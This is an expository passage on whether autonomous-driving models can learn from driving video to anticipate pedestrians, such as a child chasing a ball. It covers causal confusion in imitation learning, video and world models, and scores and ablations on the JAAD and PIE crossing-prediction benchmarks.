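Their example is a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can reach a low error by learning to brake when the light is on. It does equally well on recordings held back for testing, because the same driver produced them and the light still comes on with the brake. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on, so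 it can drive straight at a pedestrian. A network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

A real system can have this problem without a dashboard light, because a car's recent movements reveal much the same information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's own recent path.

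| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert's actions (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. The doubling in collisions is uncertain because the counts varied a lot between runs, but better prediction combined with worse driving is the characteristic sign of causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they printed the previous move on the screen.

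Slowing for a ball looks especially hard to learn from driving recordings. Suppose a driver eases off for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second. Only the ball explains the driver's action in the first few frames. In the other 25 or so, the car is already slowing, so a network can predict accurately that it will keep slowing without using the ball. A network that has learned to continue what the car is already doing will score well on the whole recording, but it will not slow down when it meets a ball at a steady 30 mph.

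Remedies exist, but they need more than recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to drive with many different subsets of its inputs hidden, then identified the best subset either by asking an expert what to do where the versions disagreed or by letting each version drive and comparing the results. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of failures "a standing hazard" of imitation learning and distinguishes two well-known instances in driving: networks that keep a stopped car stopped, and networks that repeat their last action. Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for the other.

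### What careful drivers put into the recordings

A model can learn caution from recordings in which no child runs out. On the figures above, ten balls roll out with no child for every one that a child follows, and in many of the cases without a child, the driver slows down anyway. Wherever the driver's expectation came from, the recording shows its effect on the car's speed. A model that copies the slowing benefits from that expectation without having any of the driver's experience.

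If drivers slow down half the time when a ball appears and one time in twenty at otherwise similar moments, a dozen clips are enough to show the connection to anyone who knows to look at the ball. A network, however, has to be trained to pick out the ball from everything else in the scene. The rarity of these clips is therefore partly a search problem, and a developer can solve much of it by finding the clips and training the network on them more often.

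Elluswamy argues for learning from human driving because what people want from a car is so hard to write down. For this reason, Tesla replaced its separate programs for seeing and planning with a single network that turns video into control actions. Elluswamy showed clips of one Tesla waiting for the last of some chickens to cross a road and another reversing to go around geese that were standing still, though nobody had written a rule for either situation. In a third clip, a car ahead began to spin, and the Tesla braked at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane.

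These clips are impressive, and the last one shows real anticipation. But a company chose them and didn't say how often the system fails in similar situations. The animal or vehicle was also in view in each clip. Elluswamy also replayed an old incident in which a Tesla had passed too close to a pedestrian. The newer network moved over much earlier, "as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind the car". A driver who had seen a ball would start to react before then.

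A model that copies the average driver in a fleet would learn to be less cautious than the best drivers, unless the developer selects whom to copy. The fleet's recordings include novices, who often fail to slow for precursors, and experienced drivers, who miss some too. Even if the model learns to slow for balls, it may only be following the rule about small round things.

### Rare cases from scale and simulation

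A large enough fleet records rare events often. Elluswamy spoke of refining 500 years of driving, and according to an anonymous set of notes on the slides, also called *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the fleet can provide that much every day. If so, the daily total at 30 mph is about 130 million miles and, on the assumptions above, includes some 260 children following balls. This is far more driving than Tesla can store, so the cars have to select what to send. Some use explicit triggers or small networks that detect particular situations, and others compare what the model predicted with what happened.

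Comparing the driver's actions with the model's prediction is the more promising way to find clips of events such as a ball rolling into the road. A trigger for balls works only if an engineer has thought of balls, and nobody will think of everything. But when a driver slows for no reason the model can account for, the prediction is wrong, and the car can save the clip without anybody having named the cause. This would save clips in which a driver slows only as a precaution, as well as those in which a child runs out. Liu and Feng recommend a similar approach, training only on critical events, and warn that crashes would not be enough without near misses.

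Simulation is the other source. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network inside a simulator made from real recordings. One version of the simulator was a learned model that generates what the car would see. Tesla also has a learned simulator, which produces video for all eight cameras in response to steering and braking. Wayve, a British developer, has pursued the same combination of end-to-end learning and generated data since 2017, according to the host's introduction to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

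Simulators work well against causal confusion because the network is trained on the results of its own actions. A habit of carrying on regardless leads to a simulated collision, and training can then correct the habit. Simulators help less with rare events. Tesla's engineers can make a vehicle cut across the car's path, and presumably they could roll a thousand balls into the road. Whether children follow the balls depends either on the engineers, who would then be supplying that expectation themselves, or on the simulator, which can only repeat what it learned from the same fleet's recordings.

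### A lesson in every frame

The driver's controls provide two numbers at each moment, and most of the time these are uninformative because the driver is just driving along. A network can learn much more from the same recording by predicting the next frame of video. Each frame from a five-megapixel camera has five million pixels to predict, and the predictions can be checked against the recorded frame. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because nobody has to label the data.

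Training a model to predict what happens next in driving recordings weakens two of the objections. The model can learn from ordinary footage, since even a clip of a man chasing his hat along a pavement contains information about how people react when they drop things. The training would also favour the rule "children follow balls" over "brake for small round things", at least slightly, because only the rule about children helps predict what will appear from behind a parked car.

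How much a network is penalised for failing to predict that a child will follow a ball into the road depends on the training method. Suppose a child follows 9 per cent of balls. A network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting the average of all possible futures, which is an empty road with a child showing at 9 per cent strength. Leaving out this faint image increases the error very little. The car may also have driven past before the child comes out, in which case only a rear camera records the outcome.

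*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts a summary of the missing part of a video, as lists of numbers, instead of its pixels. This avoids the blurred images that pixel prediction can produce. Its developers trained it on a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data, after which it could plan a robot arm's movements. They hope that models trained this way will plan in new situations as people do. But internet video includes many scenes of playgrounds and family gardens. If a model learned about children from those scenes, that would show that text is unnecessary, but not whether driving recordings are enough.

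### Testing with a pushchair

A novel-precursor test, which uses a cue absent from the training data, can distinguish a general prior from a memorised pattern, but it is harder to design than it sounds. Any competent car brakes for a pushchair in its lane because the pushchair is an obstacle, so the test has to measure what the car does after the pushchair has left the lane.

| Scene | If the model has a general prior about people | If it brakes for small round moving things | Comparison scene |
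|---|---|---|---|
| An empty pushchair rolls out from behind a van and stops on the far pavement | Stays slow past the van, because somebody may run after it | Speeds up again | A wheeled bin takes the same path in a high wind |
| A dog crosses the road trailing its lead | Stays slow, because the owner may be chasing it | Speeds up once the dog is clear | The same dog without a lead |
| A football falls off a lorry on a motorway | Deals with the ball but expects no child | Brakes hard, a false alarm | The same football rolls out between parked cars |

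The comparison scenes matter as much as the others. A car that stays slow for both the pushchair and the bin may have learned to be careful whenever anything comes out from behind a van, which is sensible but isn't knowledge about people. The two dog scenes differ only by the lead, so a difference in speed would be hard to explain except by what the lead means. The football scene tests for the opposite failure, because the ball looks the same even though its meaning has changed.

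*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like these to test video generators. The two versions in each pair start from the same image and differ only in what the person in it believes, wants or has noticed. The score is how often the generated behaviour is right in both versions. A model that always produces the more likely action can therefore get half of the individual answers right and still score zero.

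If a model trained only on driving recordings passed with several new cues, that would show that recordings can be enough. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a larger model or a better selection of clips might have passed. The tester must also be sure that the cue is new to the model. The tester can search driving recordings for pushchairs, but it is nearly impossible to be sure with a model trained on much of the internet, because a runaway pram is a stock scene in films and people have written about it for a century.

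### Infants, networks and goals

To predict that the child will chase the ball, a model needs to have learned that people act to achieve goals. The child will run to where the ball is now, not to where the child last had it. Psychologists have tested whether babies know this, and Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to neural networks in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*.

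The Baby Intuitions Benchmark consists of short, silent animations in which simple shapes move around a grid. In one task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. If the shape goes to the same place as before and reaches the other object, an observer who thought it wanted the first object should be surprised. Babies show surprise by looking longer. In another task, a shape has been going around a barrier to reach an object, and the barrier disappears. An observer should be surprised if the shape still takes the detour.

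Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds over video calls, 26 in a first experiment and 58 in a second. In both experiments, the babies looked longer at the shape that went to the wrong object and at the one that took the needless detour, though the result for the swapped objects was only just statistically significant. The babies showed no reliable difference in looking time on the second experiment's four other tasks, which covered questions such as whether a new character shares the old one's goal.

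The three networks first learned from thousands of animations of simpler behaviour in the same grid. Two predicted the shape's next movement, and the third predicted the whole next frame. The researchers used a network's largest prediction error as the measure of its surprise. All three passed the detour test, more clearly than the babies did. None passed the swapped-objects test. One network's error was larger when the shape went to a new place, and the other two, including the one that predicted frames, showed no clear difference. Scoring zero on all six tasks would have matched the babies' pattern of surprise more closely than any of the networks did.

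Unlike the babies, the networks seemed to have learned that nobody needs a key once the barrier around an object no longer blocks the way, but they succeeded only when the barrier had vanished from the picture. They failed when it was still there but out of the way, which shows that they were relying on a shortcut.

The babies had one advantage over the networks in this comparison, because they had spent eleven months watching people, while the networks had seen only cartoons of shapes in a grid. So the experiment shows that predicting frames does not automatically produce an understanding of goals, but it shows much less about what a network would learn from a million hours of video. Passing the test wouldn't be conclusive either, since Mitchell warned, in the essay republished by The Wire, that a program trained for infant tests could pass them without general intelligence.

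Another approach is to build in an understanding of how agents choose goals and act on them, as *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) does. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested a similar idea on animations of two shapes that help, ignore or obstruct each other. Their program simulates what the shapes would do under each possible combination of goals, and favours the combinations whose simulated paths best match those in the animation. People identified the goals correctly 78 per cent of the time. The program did about as well in three of the four kinds of scene, and it beat both a network trained on such animations and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025.

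When two shapes pulled an object in opposite directions, the trained network never recognised them as adversaries and often classified them as cooperating. The shapes were moving together, and in most scenes shapes that move together are friends. But the program's success doesn't show how a machine could learn about goals, because its designers supplied the list of possible goals and the assumption that shapes plan. To anticipate that a child might follow a ball into the road, such a program would need someone to supply the possibility of a child.

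### What video models had learned by 2026

Much larger video models have since learned some of what babies know about objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measured surprise by prediction error, much as Stojnić and colleagues did, but with models trained on natural video instead of cartoons. Their understanding still has gaps. In one scene examined in *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball rolls behind a screen and should come out again. A V-JEPA model's surprise rose when the ball first entered, but when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no greater if it didn't. The researchers attributed this to the model having to look back almost 200 frames. This is only one scene, but a model that loses track of a hidden ball seems unlikely to keep track of a hidden child.

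Understanding people is a separate matter. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) asked 245 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three clips of everyday interactions. They then checked how well various models' measures of similarity matched the answers. Disagreement among the participants limited the best possible score to 0.213.

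| What the similarity came from | Variation in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller version | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 |
| Best of the other video models | 0.124 |
| A text model that read one-sentence captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2 after fine-tuning on people's judgements | 0.172 |

A text model that never saw the clips matched people's judgements better than a model trained on a million hours of video, which supports the view that text supplies something video doesn't. The last row is evidence against that view. Fine-tuning changed fewer than 2 per cent of the video model's parameters and used only 200 clips, so the model probably already contained much of the relevant information, organised in a way that didn't match how people see things. Fine-tuning on the captions' similarities instead brought its score only to 0.123, so the gain did not come from text. However,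 judging which clips are alike is very different from predicting what somebody will do next.

Video generators have to make that prediction. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned classic psychology experiments into written prompts that stop before the outcome, and used a vision-language model to score the resulting videos. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6 per cent overall and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 72.4. Both scored 85 per cent on scenes in which a person has to choose the right tool. Both also did better on the hard versions than on the easy ones, so neither needed obvious cues. The scores also reward plausible images and faithfulness to the prompt, which inflates the totals somewhat. Still, these models have evidently learned a good deal about why people do things.

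In 2026, Li and colleagues gave 11 video generators a harder task: continuing an image from a description of the person's state of mind, but not of any action. Veo 3.1 was again among the best, showing the intended action in 59.5 per cent of videos and in both videos of 54.2 per cent of the pairs. The worst generator showed it in 11.9 per cent of videos. Yet nearly all the videos looked realistic and were consistent with common sense about objects.

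The generators' most common mistake was to make people act on what the picture showed instead of on what the person knew. For example, someone who wrongly believed that an object was in a box should have opened the box, but went to the object's real location instead. This mistake would matter on a street. If a child behind a parked van doesn't know that a car is coming, a model with this bias would still expect the child to stop at the kerb, because the car is visible in the video.

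None of these models learned from driving recordings alone. The generators take written prompts, so they also learned from descriptions of video, and the V-JEPA models learned from internet video. Their results are evidence about what models can learn from video in general, but a fleet's recordings show a narrower range of everyday life, mostly from the road.

### What would settle it

Part of the disagreement is logical and will persist however much data is collected, because any finite set of recordings fits more than one rule. Children learn by watching despite the same ambiguity, so it cannot show that driving data is insufficient. It does mean that good performance on more of the same data doesn't prove the data is sufficient.

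The remaining questions are empirical. Tesla or another company with a large fleet could count the balls in its recordings to replace the guesses above. It could also measure how often drivers slow when no child appears, which would show how much caution the recordings contain for a network to copy. Developers can check for causal confusion by comparing how well a network predicts drivers' actions with how well it drives, as Wang and colleagues did. Elluswamy said that networks can look excellent on recordings without driving well, so Tesla has presumably made this comparison.

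A learned simulator would allow an even more direct test. Researchers could start it a thousand times with a ball rolling out from behind a parked car and count how often a child appears. If the simulator learned only from driving recordings, and children appear about as often as they do in that situation on real streets, then the recordings did contain the expectation that a child may follow a ball. Repeating the test with a pushchair would show how general that expectation is.

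## Benchmarks of pedestrian prediction learned from driving video

Researchers have tested what models learn from driving video mainly through crossing prediction. A model is given a short clip with a box around one pedestrian and predicts whether that person will cross in front of the car. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way, nearly all on the same two public datasets, and the best are now right about nine times out of ten. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models have learned anything like a driver's expectations.

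### JAAD and PIE

Both datasets come from York University in Toronto. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of 346 clips lasting 5 to 15 seconds, which were cut from about 240 hours of driving, according to *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016). The clips total about 45 minutes, or about 0.3 per cent of the footage, and focus on people at the point of crossing. *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) reports that 286 of the clips are from Europe and 60 from North America. Of the 2,786 pedestrians in the clips, 686 have labels for behaviour such as walking, looking or crossing, and 495 of those cross.

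Researchers use JAAD in two versions. JAADbeh contains only the pedestrians with behaviour labels. JAADall adds about 2,100 others, whom Landry and Akhloufi (2025) describe in *TrajFusionNet* as visible but away from the road and not crossing.

*PIE*, or Pedestrian Intention Estimation (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019), is closer to ordinary driving. It contains over six hours of video filmed in downtown Toronto, by day and in sunny or overcast weather, with labels for 1,842 pedestrians close enough to the road to matter to the driver. It also includes the car's speed from a sensor, whereas JAAD gives only categories such as "moving slow".

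These choices determine what share of the pedestrians cross. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) uses versions in which 402 of 648 pedestrians cross in JAADbeh (62 per cent), 490 of 2,580 in JAADall (19 per cent) and 512 of 1,842 in PIE (28 per cent). *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) counts by training clip instead of by person and reports similar shares for the two larger sets, 20 per cent for JAAD and 25 per cent for PIE.

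### From half a second of film to a probability

Most studies follow a protocol that Iuliia Kotseruba and colleagues published in 2021. The model observes 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds after the last frame. This gap is called the prediction horizon.

The model in *CIPF* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2023) takes typical inputs from each frame. The corners of the box around the pedestrian give four numbers, and their changes from frame to frame show which way the person is moving across the picture and how fast the car is closing in. A separate program finds 18 points on the body, mostly joints, whose coordinates give another 36 numbers for the person's pose. A network already trained to recognise objects in photographs turns a crop of the image, one and a half times the size of the box, into a list of numbers. The car's speed adds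 one more number. CIPF also uses the whole image and several variants of these inputs.

The model then has to combine the frames. CIPF uses gated recurrent units, which read the frames in order and keep a running summary:

new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate

The network computes the candidate from the current frame and the old summary. It also computes z, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the summary to replace. An attention step gives more weight to the frames that matter most, and a final layer reduces everything to a single score s, which becomes a probability of crossing:

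p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model predicts a crossing if p, its estimated probability that the pedestrian will cross, is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the model to bring p closer to 1 for pedestrians who crossed and closer to 0 for those who did not.

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, September 2026) replaces the recurrent units with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It first predicts the pedestrian's box and the car's speed for the next two seconds, then uses these predictions along with the observed past. It also draws the boxes onto the image. Another part of the model simplifies the scene to the distances and angles between the pedestrian and seven other things: two other pedestrians, two vehicles, two points on the road and one on the pavement. A ball isn't one of the seven, although it would still appear in the image.

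Many of these models learn from more than driving recordings, since they include image networks pretrained on photographs or sports videos. CIPF and TrajFusionNet+ use no text pretraining, unlike some other crossing predictors, which are built on vision-language models.

### How to read the scores

Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a test and 20 of them cross. The table compares a model against two rules that ignore the video.

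| | Crossers predicted to cross (of 20) | Others predicted to cross (of 80) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 8 | 88% | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| "Nobody crosses" | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| "Everybody crosses" | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low:

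F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second row shows why accuracy should be reported with the share of pedestrians who cross. A rule that never predicts a crossing is 80 per cent accurate but misses every pedestrian who crosses.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct predictions of crossing against false ones, uses the probabilities themselves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of pedestrians who cross, but precision does. If only 10 of 1,000 pedestrians crossed, the model in the table would correctly predict 8 of the crossings but raise 99 false alarms, giving a precision of about 7 per cent.

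Training usually makes the probabilities harder to interpret. Because crossers are the minority in most of the data, Gesnouin and colleagues weighted them more heavily so that both groups counted equally. This keeps a model from always predicting that nobody crosses, but it also means the model doesn't learn the overall rate of crossing. In the ideal case, an output of p gives a likelihood ratio of p / (1 − p), which must be multiplied by the prior odds of crossing to get the actual odds. For example, if 20 per cent of pedestrians cross, an output of 0.5 means a 20 per cent chance of crossing.

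### How well the models do

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another recent model, ADAPT. The table compares the results of ADAPT and TrajFusionNet+ with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Landry and Akhloufi's comparison includes PedFormer, a model from 2023.

| Dataset | Crossers | Same answer every time | Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
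|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 28% | 72% | TrajFusionNet+ | 93% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| PIE | 28% | 72% | ADAPT | 92% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| JAADall | 19% | 81% | TrajFusionNet+ | 89% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| JAADall | 19% | 81% | ADAPT | 91% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| JAADall | 19% | 81% | PedFormer | 93% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| JAADbeh | 62% | 62% | ADAPT | 74% | 0.70 | 0.83 |

On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ avoids about three quarters of the errors that would result from always giving the same answer, which is impressive given only half a second of video. On JAADall, it avoids fewer than half. PedFormer has the highest accuracy in the table for JAADall, but it missed 54 per cent of the people who crossed.

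JAADbeh is the hardest of the three because nearly everyone in it is near the road and might cross. Predicting that everyone crosses gives an F1 of about 0.77 there. PCPA, the model that Kotseruba and colleagues introduced with their protocol, did worse in ADAPT's comparison, with an F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 56 per cent.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. PCPA's AUC on PIE is 0.85 in the ADAPT comparison and 0.91 in the TrajFusionNet+ comparison, a larger gap than the improvement reported for most new models over their predecessors. *MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built ADAPT, reports an AUC of 0.95 on PIE and 0.94 on JAAD for another model, but with a different frame rate and its own split of the data. Older models also score much higher in that comparison, where PCPA's F1 on JAAD is 0.75, against 0.57 and 0.52 in the other two.

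### Predicting further ahead

One to two seconds is a short warning, since Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate in *GLANCE-LT* that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction they reviewed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds.

Ham and colleagues tested CIPF on PIE at four horizons:

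| Prediction horizon | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 91% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 2 seconds | 84% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 3 seconds | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 seconds | 78% | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Raw accuracy makes the predictions look more robust than they are, because always predicting that the pedestrian won't cross would be right about 72 per cent of the time. CIPF beats that baseline by 19 percentage points at one second but by only 6 at four seconds. The older model that Ham and colleagues tested alongside it declined in the same way.

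Other models also become less accurate as they predict further ahead. *PIP-Net* (2024) reports 85.4 per cent accuracy two seconds ahead and 79.3 per cent between two and four, using its own protocol. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports a decline at two to three seconds and attributes it to the unpredictability of people and cities.

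Unpredictability is surely part of the explanation, since many people have not yet decided what to do four seconds beforehand. The evidence is also different that early, because most of the bodily cues that someone is about to step off the kerb haven't appeared yet, and movement barely separates people who will cross from those who won't. The prediction then has to come from the setting and what people usually do there. A good prior should therefore help most at long horizons, where these models are weakest. An AUC of 0.74 is still well above chance, so CIPF has learned something useful about who will cross, though the result doesn't show what.

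### Crossing and wanting to cross

Papers in this field usually call the task "intention prediction", but the labels record what people did, from the car's point of view. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that a pedestrian counts as crossing only if their path cuts in front of the approaching car. Somebody who waits for the car to pass and then crosses behind it is labeled as not crossing, even though they wanted to cross all along.

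Rasouli and colleagues tried to measure the intention separately. They asked observers to judge it from video, because establishing the truth would have meant interviewing people in the street and watching what they did after the car had gone, which they considered impractical. For each of the 1,842 pedestrians in PIE, they made a clip of about three seconds that ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person crossed or could have crossed. An arrow pointed to the pedestrian, and observers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people watched every clip in a laboratory, and ten more rated each clip online, giving 27,630 answers from over 700 people.

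| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Observers thought the person wanted to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Observers thought the person did not | 2 | 430 |

(York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different counts.) Observers almost always recognised the intention of people who went on to cross. But only 36 per cent of the people who seemed to want to cross did so in front of the car, so a model that judged intentions exactly as these observers did would predict crossing with low precision.

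The laboratory and online ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the averages. Individual raters agreed less. At least 14 of the 15 chose the same answer for only about 17 per cent of the clips, although the difference between "yes" and "probably" is small. Bus stops near crossings caused some of the confusion, since the raters could not tell who was waiting for a bus. Even when raters agreed, they could be wrong, because they may share mistaken assumptions about people standing at a kerb.

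PIE's own intention model agreed with the observers 79 per cent of the time. The observers thought 77 per cent of the pedestrians wanted to cross, so always answering yes would have done almost as well.

### The driver's decision in the data

Whether a pedestrian crosses in front of a car depends partly on the driver. A pedestrian who would wait if the driver kept going may step out if the driver slows down, and the clip then counts as a crossing instead of a non-crossing. A model that receives the car's speed may therefore detect that the driver has already decided to yield.

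Researchers have measured how much the models depend on speed by removing that input and comparing the scores, a method called ablation. When Ham and colleagues removed speed from CIPF, its AUC fell by 0.052, more than when they removed any of the other seven inputs, and its F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Removing the pedestrian's pose reduced the AUC by 0.017. Landry and Akhloufi found a similar effect in TrajFusionNet+ on PIE, where removing speed lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.81 and raised the share of crossers the model missed from 12 to 24 per cent.

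This would be a serious problem in a self-driving car. In the recordings, a human driver noticed the pedestrian and slowed down, and the model may have used that slowing to predict the crossing. When the model is in control, the car doesn't slow down until the model predicts a crossing, so the cue is missing when it is needed, as with the dashboard brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example of causal confusion. If so, part of the model's benchmark score reflects the driver's anticipation rather than its own.

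But the ablations don't prove that this is how the models use speed. Pedestrians step out more readily in front of a slow car, and people naturally cross in front of cars waiting at a red light. A driverless car could legitimately use both facts. On JAADall, removing speed reduced TrajFusionNet+'s F1 only from 0.73 to 0.71, even though one of JAAD's speed categories is "decelerating". This is some evidence against the shortcut, although most non-crossers in JAADall are away from the road and may be easy to identify without speed.

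A more direct test would give a trained model the same clip with a false speed, or compare clips in which the driver slowed for the pedestrian with clips in which the driver slowed for a traffic light. Until someone runs such a test, the PIE scores of models that aren't given the car's speed are the better guide to what a model has learned about pedestrians.

### Testing on other streets

A model that had learned general facts about how people cross roads should do reasonably well on streets it had never seen. Gesnouin and colleagues tested this with 11 models, training each on one dataset and testing it on another. They left out the car's speed because JAAD has no sensor readings for it. Every model did worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guessing that matched the proportion of pedestrians who crossed. Models trained on JAADall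 did well only on JAADbeh, which is a subset of it.

They then averaged the predictions of three versions of each model, one trained on each dataset. The averaged predictions had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.78 on PIE and 0.51 to 0.63 on JAADbeh, even though one of the three versions had trained on the dataset being tested. General-purpose video networks did about as well as models designed for crossing prediction. One of these networks also gave more trustworthy probabilities when it had first trained on sports videos than when it had not. This is weak evidence that knowledge from outside driving helps.

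The two datasets differ in lighting, how large pedestrians appear in the picture, where they stand and how often something blocks the view. A human driver would hardly notice most of these differences.

Landry and Akhloufi trained models on PIE and JAADall combined and tested them on each dataset. Together with their ablation, this experiment separates the effect of speed from that of adding a second dataset.

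| TrajFusionNet+ | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAADall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same dataset, with speed | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the same dataset, without speed | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Trained on both datasets, without speed | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Training on more examples of people crossing roads made the model slightly worse on each dataset. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but a model that was learning about pedestrians in general should have improved. Training on a single dataset apparently lets the model learn peculiarities of that dataset, which help on the matching test. An older model in the same comparison failed completely on JAADall, predicting that everybody would cross.

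Prediction is harder still when the dataset changes and the horizon lengthens. Vinkestijn and You trained earlier models on PIE, which was recorded in Toronto, and tested how well they predicted crossings in JAAD four seconds ahead. The best had an AUC of 0.56. Most were below 0.5, which means they tended to give pedestrians who did not cross a higher probability of crossing than those who did.

A model trained on a small dataset would probably transfer poorly even if a large one contained everything it needed, so these results don't show that driving recordings in general are poor training data. The usual protocol yields only 4,770 training clips from PIE, many of them overlapping views of the same people, from a few hours in one city centre. Tesla's fleet can provide hundreds of years of driving every day.

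### Children and hidden pedestrians

JAAD and PIE could both be used to test predictions for children separately. According to *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), both datasets label people as child, young, adult or senior, though JAAD does so only for the 686 people with behaviour labels. A published count of the children is hard to find, and results usually combine all ages. There are probably few children, because PIE's cameras filmed a city centre rather than the residential streets where children play.

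Other driving datasets contain very few children. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled the ages of more than 90,000 people in six of these datasets and described children as "extremely underrepresented". This matters for crossing prediction because an adult who hasn't looked at the traffic will often wait, while a child may not. A model trained almost entirely on adults could score well on PIE and still wrongly predict that a child will stop at the kerb.

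Even for adults, a benchmark score combines what a model can predict from where the pedestrian is with what it can predict from half a second of their movement. The ablations suggest that movement and position contribute most. When Ham and colleagues removed the whole-scene image from CIPF, accuracy fell by one percentage point, the smallest loss for any input. Removing the pedestrian's box lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Rahman and colleagues' MTF-Net reached an AUC of 0.90 on PIE with the box and pose alone, 0.93 with the image around the pedestrian added, and 0.95 with the wider scene. The scene therefore helps a little, although ablations can understate an input's contribution when other inputs contain some of the same information.

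CIPF could hardly have learned about balls from its image of the scene in any case, because it shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. PIE's camera has a 157-degree field of view, so a football 20 metres away would be about one pixel wide in the shrunken frame.

The larger problem, which sharper images would not solve, is that every test clip has a pedestrian in view. The benchmarks can show that a model has learned how visible people behave near roads, including some of what they tend to do in particular places, but not whether it predicts that a child may appear when only a ball is in view.

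PIE could support a test that comes closer, because its video comes in continuous stretches of about ten minutes. A researcher could stop the video a second or two before each of the 514 people who crossed came into view, and ask a model how likely somebody was to appear and cross. Most of these pedestrians probably first appear in the distance, so too few may step out from behind something to give a clear result.

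## Crossing prediction with models pretrained on text and images

Models trained on a few hours of crossing video predict poorly on unfamiliar streets and when looking several seconds ahead. A vision-language model (VLM) has already learned from text and images unrelated to driving. If that pretraining gives it a driver's expectations about people, the VLM should predict crossings with little or no training on driving clips, and its advantage should be largest in those two cases. Researchers have been testing this on the JAAD and PIE datasets since 2023, with mixed results.

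### From GPT-4V to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4V zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. They drew a red box around one pedestrian, gave the model ten frames from JAAD and asked whether the person was crossing and what the person would do in the next five frames. They excluded pedestrians too small for people to make out, leaving 194 sequences. GPT-4V predicted crossing correctly 57 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the best specialised models in their comparison.

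Five consecutive frames last only a sixth of a second, so this barely tested the model's ability to predict ahead. When the researchers instead scored the model against frames spread over about 1.7 seconds, its accuracy fell only to 55 per cent.

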